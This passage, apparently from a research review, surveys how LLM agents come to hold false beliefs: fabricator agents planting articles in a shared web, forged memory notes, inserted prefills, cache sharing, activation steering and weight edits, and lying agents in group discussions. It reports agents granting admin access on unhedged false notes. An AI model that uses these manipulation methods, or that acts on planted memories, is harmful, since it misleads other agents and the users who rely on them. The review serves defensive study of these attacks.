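| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.0% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.6% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.5% | 30.1% |
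| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.0% | 60.6% |

Searching again helped every model, but by at most 5.4 points. When an agent named the invented entity, it listed that entity first in 65.3–92.4% of cases, depending on the model and whether the agent had searched again. A random order would put the entity first in a third of cases.

Recommendation rates can't be compared directly with acceptance rates, because the recommendation question made sense for only 260 of the 540 claims and acceptance varies by subject. Across the Qwen models, for example, acceptance averaged 98.1% for commerce and 72.4% for mathematics. Claude Opus 5 accepted 47.2% of claims in a fully connected network and recommended the invented entity in 15.3% of answers, but this gap doesn't show that most of the false beliefs did no harm. A fair comparison would need acceptance rates for the same 260 claims.

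Even then, the two rates would measure different things. An agent can accept that Sohwa joined IVE and still recommend three other members, so a low rate doesn't show disbelief. A high rate doesn't show belief either, because the agent could have picked a name from the other agents' messages, its own notes or the web sources, all of which were still in the prompt. Yu and colleagues give no rate for agents that had never seen the claim. That rate is probably close to zero, since a model would rarely invent the same name by chance.

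### When an agent ought to change its mind

An agent that reads credible reports of a new product should become more confident that the product exists. If the reports are forged, the attacker has succeeded, but the agent may have reasoned well. To show that it reasoned badly, a researcher has to compare its confidence with what the evidence justified.

Suppose an agent gives a claim a 2% chance of being true and then finds three articles supporting it. Each article is ten times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its prior odds by ten for each independent article:

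$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 \approx 20.4$$

Odds of 20.4 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 95%. Now suppose that one author wrote all three articles and would have written three whether or not the claim was true. Once the agent has seen the first article, the other two tell it nothing new, so it should multiply by ten only once:

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times 10 \approx 0.204$$

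That is a probability of about 17%. An agent that reaches 95% in the second case has counted one source three times.

A Claude Sonnet 5 agent made this kind of mistake in one of Yu and colleagues' trials, when it assessed the claim that Amazon had an internal drone division called Project Bindweed. In the first round, the agent found one article about the division and remained uncertain because nothing corroborated it. In the second round, it found two, described them as independent confirmation, and accepted the claim. The division doesn't exist and the original web pages never mentioned it, so both articles originated with the same fabricator.

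Articles by different authors aren't necessarily independent evidence either. In another trial, a GPT-5.5 agent accepted an invented Xiaomi wristband as real after finding three articles about it, each by a different agent. Two of those agents were honest, but any evidence they had for the wristband originated with the fabricator.

Metales and colleagues measured the effect of repetition. Without a supporting report, none of their four models accepted more than 1% of the false claims about invented people. Replacing one report with three identical copies, attributed to different outlets, raised acceptance from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after just one report.

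A note saying that all three reports came from one wire story made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, which is also hard to justify because it had accepted 64% of them on a single report, and three copies of a report are no weaker evidence than one. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because they had only the reports to go on. Accepting false claims therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is too credulous, and the change in acceptance from one copy to three is better evidence.

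Reports are often neither fully independent nor exact copies, so the right answer in the example lies between 17% and 95%. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built puzzles in which the correct probability is known exactly. Each puzzle has two sources that issue three reports apiece, and every report has a 65% chance of being right. The prompt states how closely the errors of reports from the same source are correlated. When that correlation is 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both weighted them at 1.70, while Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them at 2.64. When the three reports were bound to agree, and so were worth only one, Haiku still weighted them at 2.91.

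Telling a model to count each source once is a risky remedy. When the errors in reports from the same source were independent, this instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate because they discarded real evidence.

So the best models can do the arithmetic when told how the reports are related. Yu and colleagues' agents had to infer those relationships from titles and excerpts. The Project Bindweed agent correctly asked for corroboration but then misjudged how the reports were related. Labels stating a report's source would help only if they were reliable. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a message, even when nothing in the conversation verifies that source. However, Metales and colleagues found that a false note calling the copies independent did not significantly raise acceptance.

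Double counting explains only part of the acceptance that Yu and colleagues observed, because most of the effect came from the first fabricated article. Qwen3-8B accepted 88.1% of the claims when only one of the ten search results it saw was fabricated, and at least 98.0% when five or more were. For an ordinary product such as a fitness band, trusting one detailed article may be reasonable.

Believing articles is much less reasonable when they make claims that Yu and colleagues class as impossible, yet acceptance of these claims averaged 82.4% across four Qwen models. For example, no number of articles should persuade an agent that there is a largest prime number, because Euclid proved that there isn't one. But the claim's actual wording is that a 2024 paper identified a largest prime and claimed that none exists above it. This weakens the test, because an agent could accept that someone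 wrote such a paper without accepting its conclusion.

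## Why does an agent accept a memory it never formed?

An agent that reads a false note about its user usually has nothing to check it against. Earlier conversations with the user are no longer in the context, and the model's training didn't cover this user. Experiments support four partial explanations for why the agent accepts the note. Models can't reliably tell who wrote a passage, text in the context often overrides what they learned in training, apparent evidence persuades them even when it is misleading, and a long context can shift their positions even when nobody is trying to change them. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning before answering protects a model.

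### Telling its own text from someone else's

Chat software labels each message in the context with a role, such as user, system (the developer's instructions) or assistant (the model itself). In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open-weight models by placing the same text in each of these three roles. In 13 of them, the model's internal activity distinguished text in the assistant role from the same text in the other roles. In seven of those 13, the model's answers also identified the text as its own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 when the text was in the assistant role and at most 0.07 when it was in the other roles.

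These seven models claimed text in the assistant role even when they hadn't written it, so they were recognising a label, which anyone who edits the transcript can assign. Li and colleagues also altered the part of the models' internal activity that carries the label. When they erased it, the models almost stopped claiming the message, and when they added it to a user's message, the models claimed that message more often, though some only slightly more.

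Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that when text is labelled as one role but written in the style of another, the model internally represents it mostly as the role it sounds like.

The program usually supplies memory notes as a tool result or as part of the standing instructions, and rarely under the assistant label. A forged note arrives under the same label as a genuine one. If the model treats a note as its own, that is probably because of how the note is worded or because the program introduces it as a memory.

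Some experimental systems link models more closely by letting one read another's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the text the other has processed. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) linked two copies of one model that had different private priorities. When the partner's cache was laid over the receiving copy's own context, that copy gave the partner's priority as its own in about half of its answers, even though the cached text named the priority's owner. Moving the cache in front of the context reduced this rate to 5% for Qwen3-4B but only to 43% for Llama-3.1-8B.

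Some models do notice planted text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models low-stakes questions, such as whether they prefer indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite preference, either as a piece of reasoning, the start of an answer or a complete earlier reply. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, it said yes in 9–35% of cases, depending on the kind of insertion. It never said yes when it had written the text itself. The detection rate was lowest for the complete earlier reply, which most resembles a planted memory.

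These rates understate what the model can do because the researchers didn't let it reason before giving its verdict. With the most effective questioning, it caught 95% of the inserted reasoning.

Noticing an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. After a false earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without flagging the reply in 28% of cases, and flagged the reply but went along with it in 4%. When the insertion was the start of an answer, it resisted without flagging the text in 12% of cases, and flagged the text but went along with it in 28%. Whether an agent objects to a memory therefore doesn't reliably show whether it will follow it.

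In longer programming tasks, whether the models claimed work as their own depended on more than who had done it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful work than failed work, while Claude Opus 4.6 denied having done most of its own successful work.

### Memory of an intention

A model could detect a planted answer by rereading the transcript and judging whether it would have written those words, or by checking the answer against what it had been about to say at the time. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that tested whether models use the second method.

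The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind. They filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model typically replied that it was an accident. In another version, they first computed the pattern of internal activity that represents the word by comparing the model's activity when asked about that word with its activity for other words. They added this pattern while the model read the sentence, before the filled-in answer. The model then disowned the word less often. In the published examples, it also invented a reason for having thought of the word, much as people in choice-blindness experiments justify answers they never gave.

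The text was the same in both versions, so a model that judged only by the text would have given the same answer both times. Two controls, run on 50 pairs of sentences and words, strengthen the result. The matching pattern had a larger effect than a pattern for a different word, and adding the matching pattern after the filled-in answer had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to check its answer partly against its earlier internal activity, and changing that activity can give it a false memory of an intention.

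The experiment tests only a narrow kind of memory, of single words the model is asked about one turn later, and Claude models are trained to notice when someone attributes words to them that they didn't write. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and it depended on adding the pattern slightly past the middle of the model's layers. In a separate task, where the model had to notice and name an inserted concept, insertion worked best about two thirds of the way through the layers, and Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time. The researchers conclude that several mechanisms are at work, each in different situations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, attributes the ability to notice inserted concepts largely to post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to act as an assistant.

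G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar check in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began the answer for it with "Haggis is". The model correctly reported that the opening wasn't its own. When they replaced its stored activity for the question with the activity from a question about haggis, it stopped reporting this. The swap suppressed detection in all five subject areas they tried, including sports and chemical elements. The reverse swap made the model disown answers it had chosen freely. Both swaps worked even after the answer was complete, so the model apparently compares the answer with its stored activity only when asked.

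To make this kind of check, the model needs the original conversation in its context so that it can recompute what it was about to say. A memory store normally returns a note without that conversation, so the model has no earlier intention to compare the note with. G. and Lindsey did not test agents that mix their own text with retrieved text.

### Context against training

A false memory sometimes contradicts something the model learned in training. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 factual questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading text to the context, such as six other agents giving the same wrong name, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

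The model resisted misinformation better when it also knew related facts. In a milder test with one misleading item from another agent, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the 35% of facts whose related facts the model knew best, and by 28.8% for the 35% whose related facts it knew least. Accuracy fell further when the misleading text was attributed to a blog, newspaper or academic paper instead of social media, especially for facts in the least-known group. When all but one of the other agents gave the wrong answer, the one correct answer helped noticeably, as the psychologist Solomon Asch also found in experiments on conformity in people.

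Limited knowledge is a good explanation for why agents accept many false memories. A model's weights contain nothing about which provider a particular company books its flights through, so nothing in them contradicts a note on the subject. Accepting such a note is also usually sensible, because most notes in most memory stores are genuine. But limited knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since Yu and colleagues' agents accepted even most of the claims classed as impossible.

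### Misleading evidence

A claim can also persuade an agent because it seems to follow from evidence. In Hu, Huang and colleagues' *Lying with Truths* (2026), models acted as analysts of six real news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. They read only true social media posts, which the researchers had chosen to suggest a false conclusion. The eight proprietary models adopted the false conclusion in 74.4% of cases on average, and the six open-weight models in 70.6%. Individual models ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. The models' stated confidence was usually around 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

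Checking the posts one at a time would have found nothing wrong, because the analysts supplied the false connection themselves. Decision-makers who relied on the analysts' reports then accepted the false conclusion in more than 60% of cases. An AI judge that could also see the original posts did only modestly better than a majority vote among analysts.

Invented evidence doesn't always make an agent more likely to act on a false claim. In Dash and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw acted on stored records of invented successes more often than on stored false statements, but HERMES acted on the false statements more often.

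### Drift without an attacker

Models also change their positions during ordinary work. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, questioned models before and after four tasks:

- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question.
- **Persuasion:** one model spends ten rounds trying to convince another.
- **Reading:** a model reads up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive political writing.
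- **Research:** a model searches the web on similar subjects and writes a report.

For debate and persuasion, the researchers used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that a model might refuse on safety grounds. For reading and research, they used 51 political survey questions. They measured stated belief by asking the model to support or oppose a position, and behaviour by giving it a task in which its choice of action implied a position. A model that supports a ban on single-use plastics, for example, might have to choose between plastic and reusable cutlery.

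The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's position changed, with stated belief first and behaviour second.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
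| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

An agent's stated beliefs and its actions often don't change together. After web research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its actions, so asking only for its opinions would have missed most of the change. In longer persuasion sessions, stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing throughout the conversation.

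The persuasion figures are for a persuader that presented relevant facts. GPT-5 changed its stated position much more often with this persuader than in open debate. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B changed theirs about as often in both settings, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so less often with the fact-based persuader.

Some of the smaller shifts could be ordinary variation, because any change of answer counts as a shift. The direction of the changes is better evidence, and Geng and colleagues report that reading moved stated beliefs towards the politics of the text. They also blanked out the sentences most related to each question. With 200 sentences blanked out of each conservative text, Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases, the same as with the full text. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information.

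That test was small, with three texts of each political leaning and ten questions, so a single answer moves a result by about three points. The results for progressive texts were also inconsistent across models. Blanking out 200 sentences lowered Grok 4's rate from 70% to 53.4% but raised DeepSeek-V3.1's from 10% to 27.8%.

Most of these questions have no correct answer, so a shift is not in itself a false belief. But if the framing of a whole text causes the shift, there is no single false line to find and delete.

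### Does reasoning protect a model?

Hu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible. Xu, Zhao and colleagues found that a model trained to reason before answering was mostly steadier than its non-reasoning counterpart. The table compares their results. Higher numbers are worse in every row, and the second study's results cover only the 35% of facts with the least-known surroundings.

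| Study and measure | Comparison | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: false conclusion adopted | Qwen2.5-7B and a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size | 67.1% | 79.2% |
| Hu and colleagues: false conclusion adopted | The same comparison at 14B | 71.9% | 76.8% |
| Hu and colleagues: false conclusion adopted, one event | Qwen2.5-7B, told to reason step by step | 67.8% | 70.9% |
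| Xu, Zhao and colleagues: accuracy lost, misleading agents | Qwen3-30B Instruct and Thinking | 28.8% | 22.6% |
| Xu, Zhao and colleagues: accuracy lost, misleading sources | Qwen3-30B Instruct and Thinking | 24.3% | 22.1% |
| Xu, Zhao and colleagues: accuracy lost, misleading agents | Qwen3-30B Instruct, told to reason step by step | 28.8% | 27.7% |
| Xu, Zhao and colleagues: accuracy lost, misleading sources | Qwen3-30B Instruct, told to reason step by step | 24.3% | 40.4% |

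Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning. The DeepSeek models differ from the Qwen2.5 models in other aspects of their training. Among the proprietary models, susceptibility fell as models became more capable, from 85.5% for GPT-4.1-nano to 65.9% for GPT-4.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that proprietary models have better safeguards. Hu and colleagues tested step-by-step prompting on only two models and one event, and it raised susceptibility by 3.1 and 4.7 points.

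Qwen3-Thinking's apparent advantage is partly due to the accuracy calculation, which excluded cases where a model gave no answer. Qwen3-Thinking declined to answer more often on the facts with the least-known surroundings. Declining avoids repeating a falsehood, but it doesn't show that the model held on to the truth. Each model also faced a different set of questions, chosen from those it had answered perfectly. On the 5% of facts with the best-known surroundings, Qwen3-Thinking did slightly worse than Qwen3-Instruct.

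A difference between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement. Qwen3-Thinking had already answered the questions correctly, so reasoning gave it a chance to recall the answers and reject the misleading text. The analysts had to connect scattered posts into a single account, so more reasoning gave them more chances to construct the false connection. This doesn't explain why step-by-step prompting hurt Qwen3-Instruct on questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Prompting an ordinary model to reason may have a different effect from training a model to reason.

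Asking models to reconsider their answers in a further turn worked more consistently. When Xu, Zhao and colleagues tried this, the loss caused by misleading agents fell from 28.8% to 16.0% for Qwen3-Instruct and from 22.6% to 15.4% for Qwen3-Thinking.

Neither study planted a memory. However long a model reasons about a false note on a user's preferences, it has no known answer to recall and no other evidence to weigh. Patlan and colleagues' false memories often worked on a reasoning model, but those tests didn't compare it with an otherwise identical model that doesn't reason.

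## Does the false belief last once the conversation is gone?

A false belief outlasts the conversation only if it is saved in text, so whether it lasts depends on what the agent wrote down and how it treats that note later. MANBENCH, Xu and colleagues' set of tests for socially induced memories, measures the two together.

### How MANBENCH works

MANBENCH has 4,838 multiple-choice questions from 20 tasks in BIG-bench, an older collection of tests for language models. The questions cover history, misconceptions, general knowledge and specialist subjects. Some are more like puzzles than tests of memory, such as closing a string of brackets or identifying the language of a sentence.

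The tested agent first answers alone. A language model then picks the most tempting wrong option, and the group argues for it. In the generic group, every agent has the same job, while in the role-based group, five agents take the roles described earlier. The tested agent answers again either at once, with the group's messages in its context, or later, with only its own summary.

Let $C$ be the set of questions the agent answered correctly alone, and $W_P$ the set it gets wrong under condition $P$. The reality shift rate is:

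$$\sigma_P = \frac{|C \cap W_P|}{|C|}$$

An agent that answers 80 questions correctly on its own and then misses 20 of them has a shift rate of 25%. The table gives the shift rates for all 13 models.

| Model | Role-based group: at once | Role-based group: later | Generic group: at once | Generic group: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.59% | 40.93% | 52.60% | 40.09% |
| GPT-4o | 55.95% | 33.61% | 46.04% | 36.53% |
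| GPT-5 | 31.03% | 1.67% | 27.42% | 2.96% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63.67% | 55.63% | 53.26% | 49.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.21% | 26.56% | 15.45% | 11.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.37% | 28.31% | 37.94% | 30.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.05% | 29.55% | 40.27% | 34.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.47% | 32.10% | 61.69% | 85.13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.13% | 19.75% | 53.34% | 21.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.81% | 13.21% | 60.60% | 43.41% |
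| Qwen3-8B | 66.84% | 55.84% | 67.94% | 50.40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.22% | 54.39% | 69.04% | 52.40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.69% | 56.85% | 66.98% | 47.65% |

Every model gave up correct answers under pressure, but in 25 of the 26 comparisons, models gave up fewer in the later test. Recovery varied widely between models. GPT-5 recovered almost all the correct answers it had given up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered few. Model size alone didn't protect against pressure. Xu and colleagues found that 89.3% of Qwen3-8B's initially correct answers went wrong in at least one of the four group conditions, compared with 92.2% for Qwen3-235B.

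Adding more agents to the generic group raised the shift rate until it levelled off at about seven agents. With assigned roles, the effect peaked at six agents, and with nine or more the tested agents made fewer errors than they had alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a large, well-coordinated group looks suspicious. That is plausible, but measuring the effect at different group sizes can't show why the agents changed their answers.

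### An error rate that is too high

The later results for the role-based group contain an arithmetic problem. Xu and colleagues also report each model's overall error rate, and the two measures constrain each other. If $e_0$ is the error rate alone and $\sigma$ the shift rate, the later error rate $e_1$ is highest when the agent corrects none of its original mistakes:

$$e_1 \le e_0 + (1 - e_0)\,\sigma$$

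GPT-5 got 17.63% of the questions wrong alone and had a later shift rate of 1.67%, so its later error rate can't exceed

$$0.1763 + 0.8237 \times 0.0167 \approx 0.190$$

or 19.0%. The reported rate is 39.33%. The excess amounts to nearly 1,000 of the 4,838 questions.

GPT-5 isn't the only case. In this condition, ten of the 13 models have an error rate above the maximum, though for Qwen3-8B the excess is only 0.2 points. The exceptions are GPT-4o-mini and the two Claude models. In the other three group conditions, all 39 pairs of figures are compatible. These are the five largest discrepancies, along with the smallest shift rate that would fit the reported errors:

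| Model | Highest possible error rate | Reported error rate | Reported shift rate | Smallest shift rate that fits the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.0% | 39.33% | 1.67% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 39.4% | 55.08% | 13.21% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.0% | 55.05% | 28.31% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.2% | 51.25% | 29.55% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.4% | 71.05% | 54.39% | 60.7% |

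Dividing the shifted answers by all questions instead of the initially correct ones wouldn't explain GPT-5's figures, because the maximum would then be 19.3%. Unusable answers could explain the gap if they counted as errors but not as shifts. However, GPT-5 would have had to give them to at least a fifth of the questions. The study's appendix mentions no such answers, and the generic group's later test, which ends with the same question format, has no discrepancy. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. Xu and colleagues' ICLR slides repeat their interpretation without a correction, so the mismatch remains unexplained.

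If the error rates are correct, GPT-5's shift rate fell from 31.03% to no lower than 26.3%, and most of its apparent recovery disappears. Role-play does more lasting damage than a generic group in six of the 13 models when measured by shift rate, but in 12 when measured by error rate.

The generic group gives firmer evidence that models differ. GPT-5's shift rate in that group fell from 27.42% to 2.96%, a level compatible with its error rate, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell only from 53.26% to 49.40%. The drop also varied by subject. Averaged over the models, the generic group's shift rate in the later test fell from 48.06% to 23.89% for general knowledge, but only from 59.36% to 49.70% for specialist subjects.

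### What a summary keeps

Two changes could explain why the later rates are lower. The later prompt leaves out the group's messages, so the agent no longer sees five group members pushing the wrong answer. The agent has also had an extra chance to think, because it had to write out its reasoning for the summary. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to "memory decay", but the agent's summary is text, which doesn't fade between prompts.

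GPT-5's results fit the second explanation. Its error rate in the generic group's later test was 13.58%, lower than the 17.63% it had alone. Its shift rate implies that it corrected about 37% of its original mistakes, though some of those corrections could be due to chance.

One published example shows how much an agent's later answer depends on its summary of the discussion. The question was how many tails humans have, and the group argued for three. After the generic discussion, the agent described the group's argument about embryos in its summary but rejected it, and later answered "none". After the role-based discussion, the agent conceded in its summary that humans have no visible tail but called the expert testimony compelling, and it later answered "three".

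A summary can also add a false memory of its own. In a medical example, the group persuaded an agent to change its answer about the usual cause of death in a rare bone disease. The agent's summary then began, "I recall learning about myositis ossificans progressive during my studies in pathology". No other agent had supplied this memory of medical training. Anyone who read the summary later would see the discussion presented as a personal recollection.

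Xu and colleagues don't report how often the summaries kept the false answer, a figure that would help explain why some models recovered and others didn't. Studies of memory-writing software have measured this more directly. For *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In each pair, the user states a claim in one history, while in the other the same claim comes from a source such as an outside report or the assistant's suggestion, and the user never endorses it. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from existing products, on seven models.

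On average, the saved memories omitted the unendorsed claim in 74.0% of cases, kept it with its origin in 8.2%, and gave it more authority than its source justified in 17.8%, for example by recording an outside report as a fact about the user. Memories that kept the claim therefore overstated its authority about two thirds of the time. When the researchers required the models to keep the claim, 55.8% of the memories overstated its authority, but adding an instruction to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty cut that to 9.9%.

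Agents are more likely to act on a false claim when the note recording it no longer expresses doubt. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested an agent that decided whether to grant access to Alice, a user with only viewer permissions. With the note "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models granted 81% of her requests, which was every request the false clearance would cover. With "Alice is probably an admin", two Claude models granted none and the other three models granted 24–40%. Attributing the unhedged claim to an unverified user made little difference, except that it lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's rate to 47%.

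Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, rewrote every tentative remark about Alice's promotion as fact, while a store that saved the original wording never did. Outdated beliefs also persisted when nobody had lied. When Alice had been an administrator but lost that status in a conversation the memory system never saw, the agent still granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. The rates are imprecise because the test used only 16 requests per product, but both products kept the outdated claim in all four sessions.

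### What the later test can't show

MANBENCH's later test measures how an agent uses a summary, but not whether it can retrieve one, because the program always supplies it. The agent also does no other work between the discussion and the question. The prompt tells the agent to answer based on its previous memory and thinking, so an agent that repeats the wrong answer may just be following that instruction.

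The paper also doesn't make it entirely clear who wrote the notes. The appendix prints the request for a summary in the prompt that tells an agent to write a misleading message. If the misleading agents wrote the summaries, the test would involve planted memories, not socially induced ones. In the bone disease example, the summary names all five misleading agents as colleagues, so the tested agent must have written it. The summary in the tail example names only four of the five, so the fifth could have written it.

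Erasing a note is a more direct way to test whether a belief depends on it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports a test on agents that had spent 30 hours learning to build with blocks, among other tasks. One agent built unusually low towers. Its memory file wrongly stated that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that the agent should throw them instead, a belief nobody had planted. The researchers copied the agent and erased every mention of this belief from the copy, which then built significantly taller towers. They tested only one agent, chosen because its file contained an obvious error, but the copy was otherwise identical, which links the original's poor building to the note.

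### When the deceiver leaves

A false claim can also keep influencing other agents after the agent that made it has gone. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 120 stories in which someone moves an object between containers. Five agents each see some of the moves, and none knows the whole sequence. Two of them see the last move, and one of those two may lie about it. The other four agents together still have enough information to work out where the object ended up. The agents read one another's testimony, discuss it for three rounds and vote.

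In the main experiment, which used three models, at least three of the four honest agents voted for the true location in 72.50% of runs when everyone was honest and in 14.17% when one agent lied. About 85% of that gap appeared as soon as the agents had read the testimony, before any discussion.

In another experiment with GPT-5.5, the key agent left the group before the discussion. The other four agents reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 runs when it left behind no testimony, but in only 37 when it left behind false testimony. In the last round, 273 honest agents across the runs still cited the false testimony, and 197 of them adopted its conclusion. When the lying agent stayed, its story spread further, but the final outcome changed little.

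However, every later prompt included a board with all the testimony, including the liar's. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a deceiver stops talking, much as Yu and colleagues do when they withdraw their fabricators. It doesn't test whether agents would hold the false belief without the testimony.

The fall in correct majorities also overstates how badly the agents reasoned. They knew that at most one participant might be unreliable, and once the key agent had lied, the evidence was consistent with either that agent or the honest witness being wrong, so answering "unknown" was reasonable. Wrong majorities are better evidence of deception, and in the main experiment they rose from 16 to 156 of 360 runs. By the last round, the three agents that hadn't seen the final move endorsed the liar's location in 70.7% of their statements and the honest witness's in 25.4%. The lie may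 have had an advantage because at least one honest agent had truthfully reported last seeing the object in the location the liar named.

Agents with no observations of their own were more cautious than the participants. When three such observers read the finished discussions, they reached a correct majority in 32 runs and a wrong one in 18, while the participants reached a correct majority in 31 and a wrong one in 51. When observers joined the discussion, wrong majorities in the whole group fell by 90%, but correct majorities fell too.

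## How does a false belief spread from one agent to others?

In the experiments so far, false beliefs have spread mainly because many agents read the same false text. There is less evidence that a deceived agent passes the false belief to another, because in most of these experiments an agent that hears a claim second-hand can also read the original text.

### One altered agent in a chat room

In an early study, *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) planted a false belief in one agent without instructing any agent to lie. They imagined a platform where outside developers supply the agents but the platform writes all the prompts. They retrained one agent to support its answers with detailed evidence, then edited its weights so that it got a single fact wrong, such as which sport the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays.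 This agent then discussed the subject with four unaltered agents running on the same model, for three rounds in a shared chat.

Before the chat, the unaltered agents almost never gave the false answer. Afterwards, they gave it in 38–51% of cases on one set of 1,000 facts and in 22–43% on another, depending on which of three small models they ran on. The false fact began in one agent's weights but reached the others only as text. When the false answer was insulting or harmful, such as calling Lofton a beggar, the rate fell to 10–18%, which Ju and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training.

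The unaltered agents also seem to have influenced the altered one. An altered Vicuna agent gave the false answer 98.6% of the time when asked alone but only 62.7% of the time after the chat. Gemma showed a similar drop, while LLaMA 3 hardly changed. The false answer spread less in larger groups. With Vicuna, its rate fell from 45.8% with one unaltered agent to 28.8% with nine.

In another test, agents that were no longer in the chat could search an archive of old conversations. Given the ten most relevant excerpts, they produced the false answer in 40–51% of cases on the first set of facts and 26–32% on the second. Ju and colleagues call this the second hop of a chain. However, the archive held the altered agent's own messages as well as the replies, so the searching agents could have picked up the falsehood directly from the altered agent.

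### A fabricator and a searchable web

Yu and colleagues added a shared web to the conversation. Their standard network has six agents running on the same model, one fabricator and five honest agents. In a preliminary round, only the fabricator acts. It searches a web of genuine background pages, sends its neighbours a message supporting the claim and publishes an article. Ten ordinary rounds follow. In each, an agent sees the top three search results for the claim, the previous round's messages from its neighbours and its own private note, which it rewrites every round. It then chooses "accept", "reject" or "uncertain". The main measure is reach, the share of honest agents that accept the claim at round $t$:

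$$R(t) = \frac{\text{honest agents that accept at round } t}{\text{all honest agents}}$$

The 540 claims are all false by construction. Each places an invented thing in a larger group, and the researchers checked that neither existing records nor the 1,618 background pages mention it. They graded the claims on four levels:

- **Highly plausible:** an ordinary addition, such as a new member of a pop group.
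- **Moderately plausible:** something unusual but feasible, such as a secret drone division at Amazon.
- **Implausible:** a sharp break with expectations that violates no strict rule. In one example, an archaeological expedition catalogues a working electronic computer from a layer 20,000 years old.
- **Impossible:** a violation of a definition, a formal rule or a law of physics.

The study compared three network shapes. In the fully connected network, every agent hears from every other agent. In the tree, the fabricator is at the top, and agents hear only from those directly above or below them. In the third shape, the agents form two communities, and the fabricator belongs to one of them.

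The table gives the percentage of claims each model accepted when asked once with no other information, followed by reach after ten rounds. The last column covers only 100 of the claims, with a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the fabricator in a fully connected network.

| Honest agents' model | Asked alone | Fully connected | Tree | Two communities | Qwen3-8B as fabricator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 85.1 | – |
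| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 96.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.6 | 84.6 |
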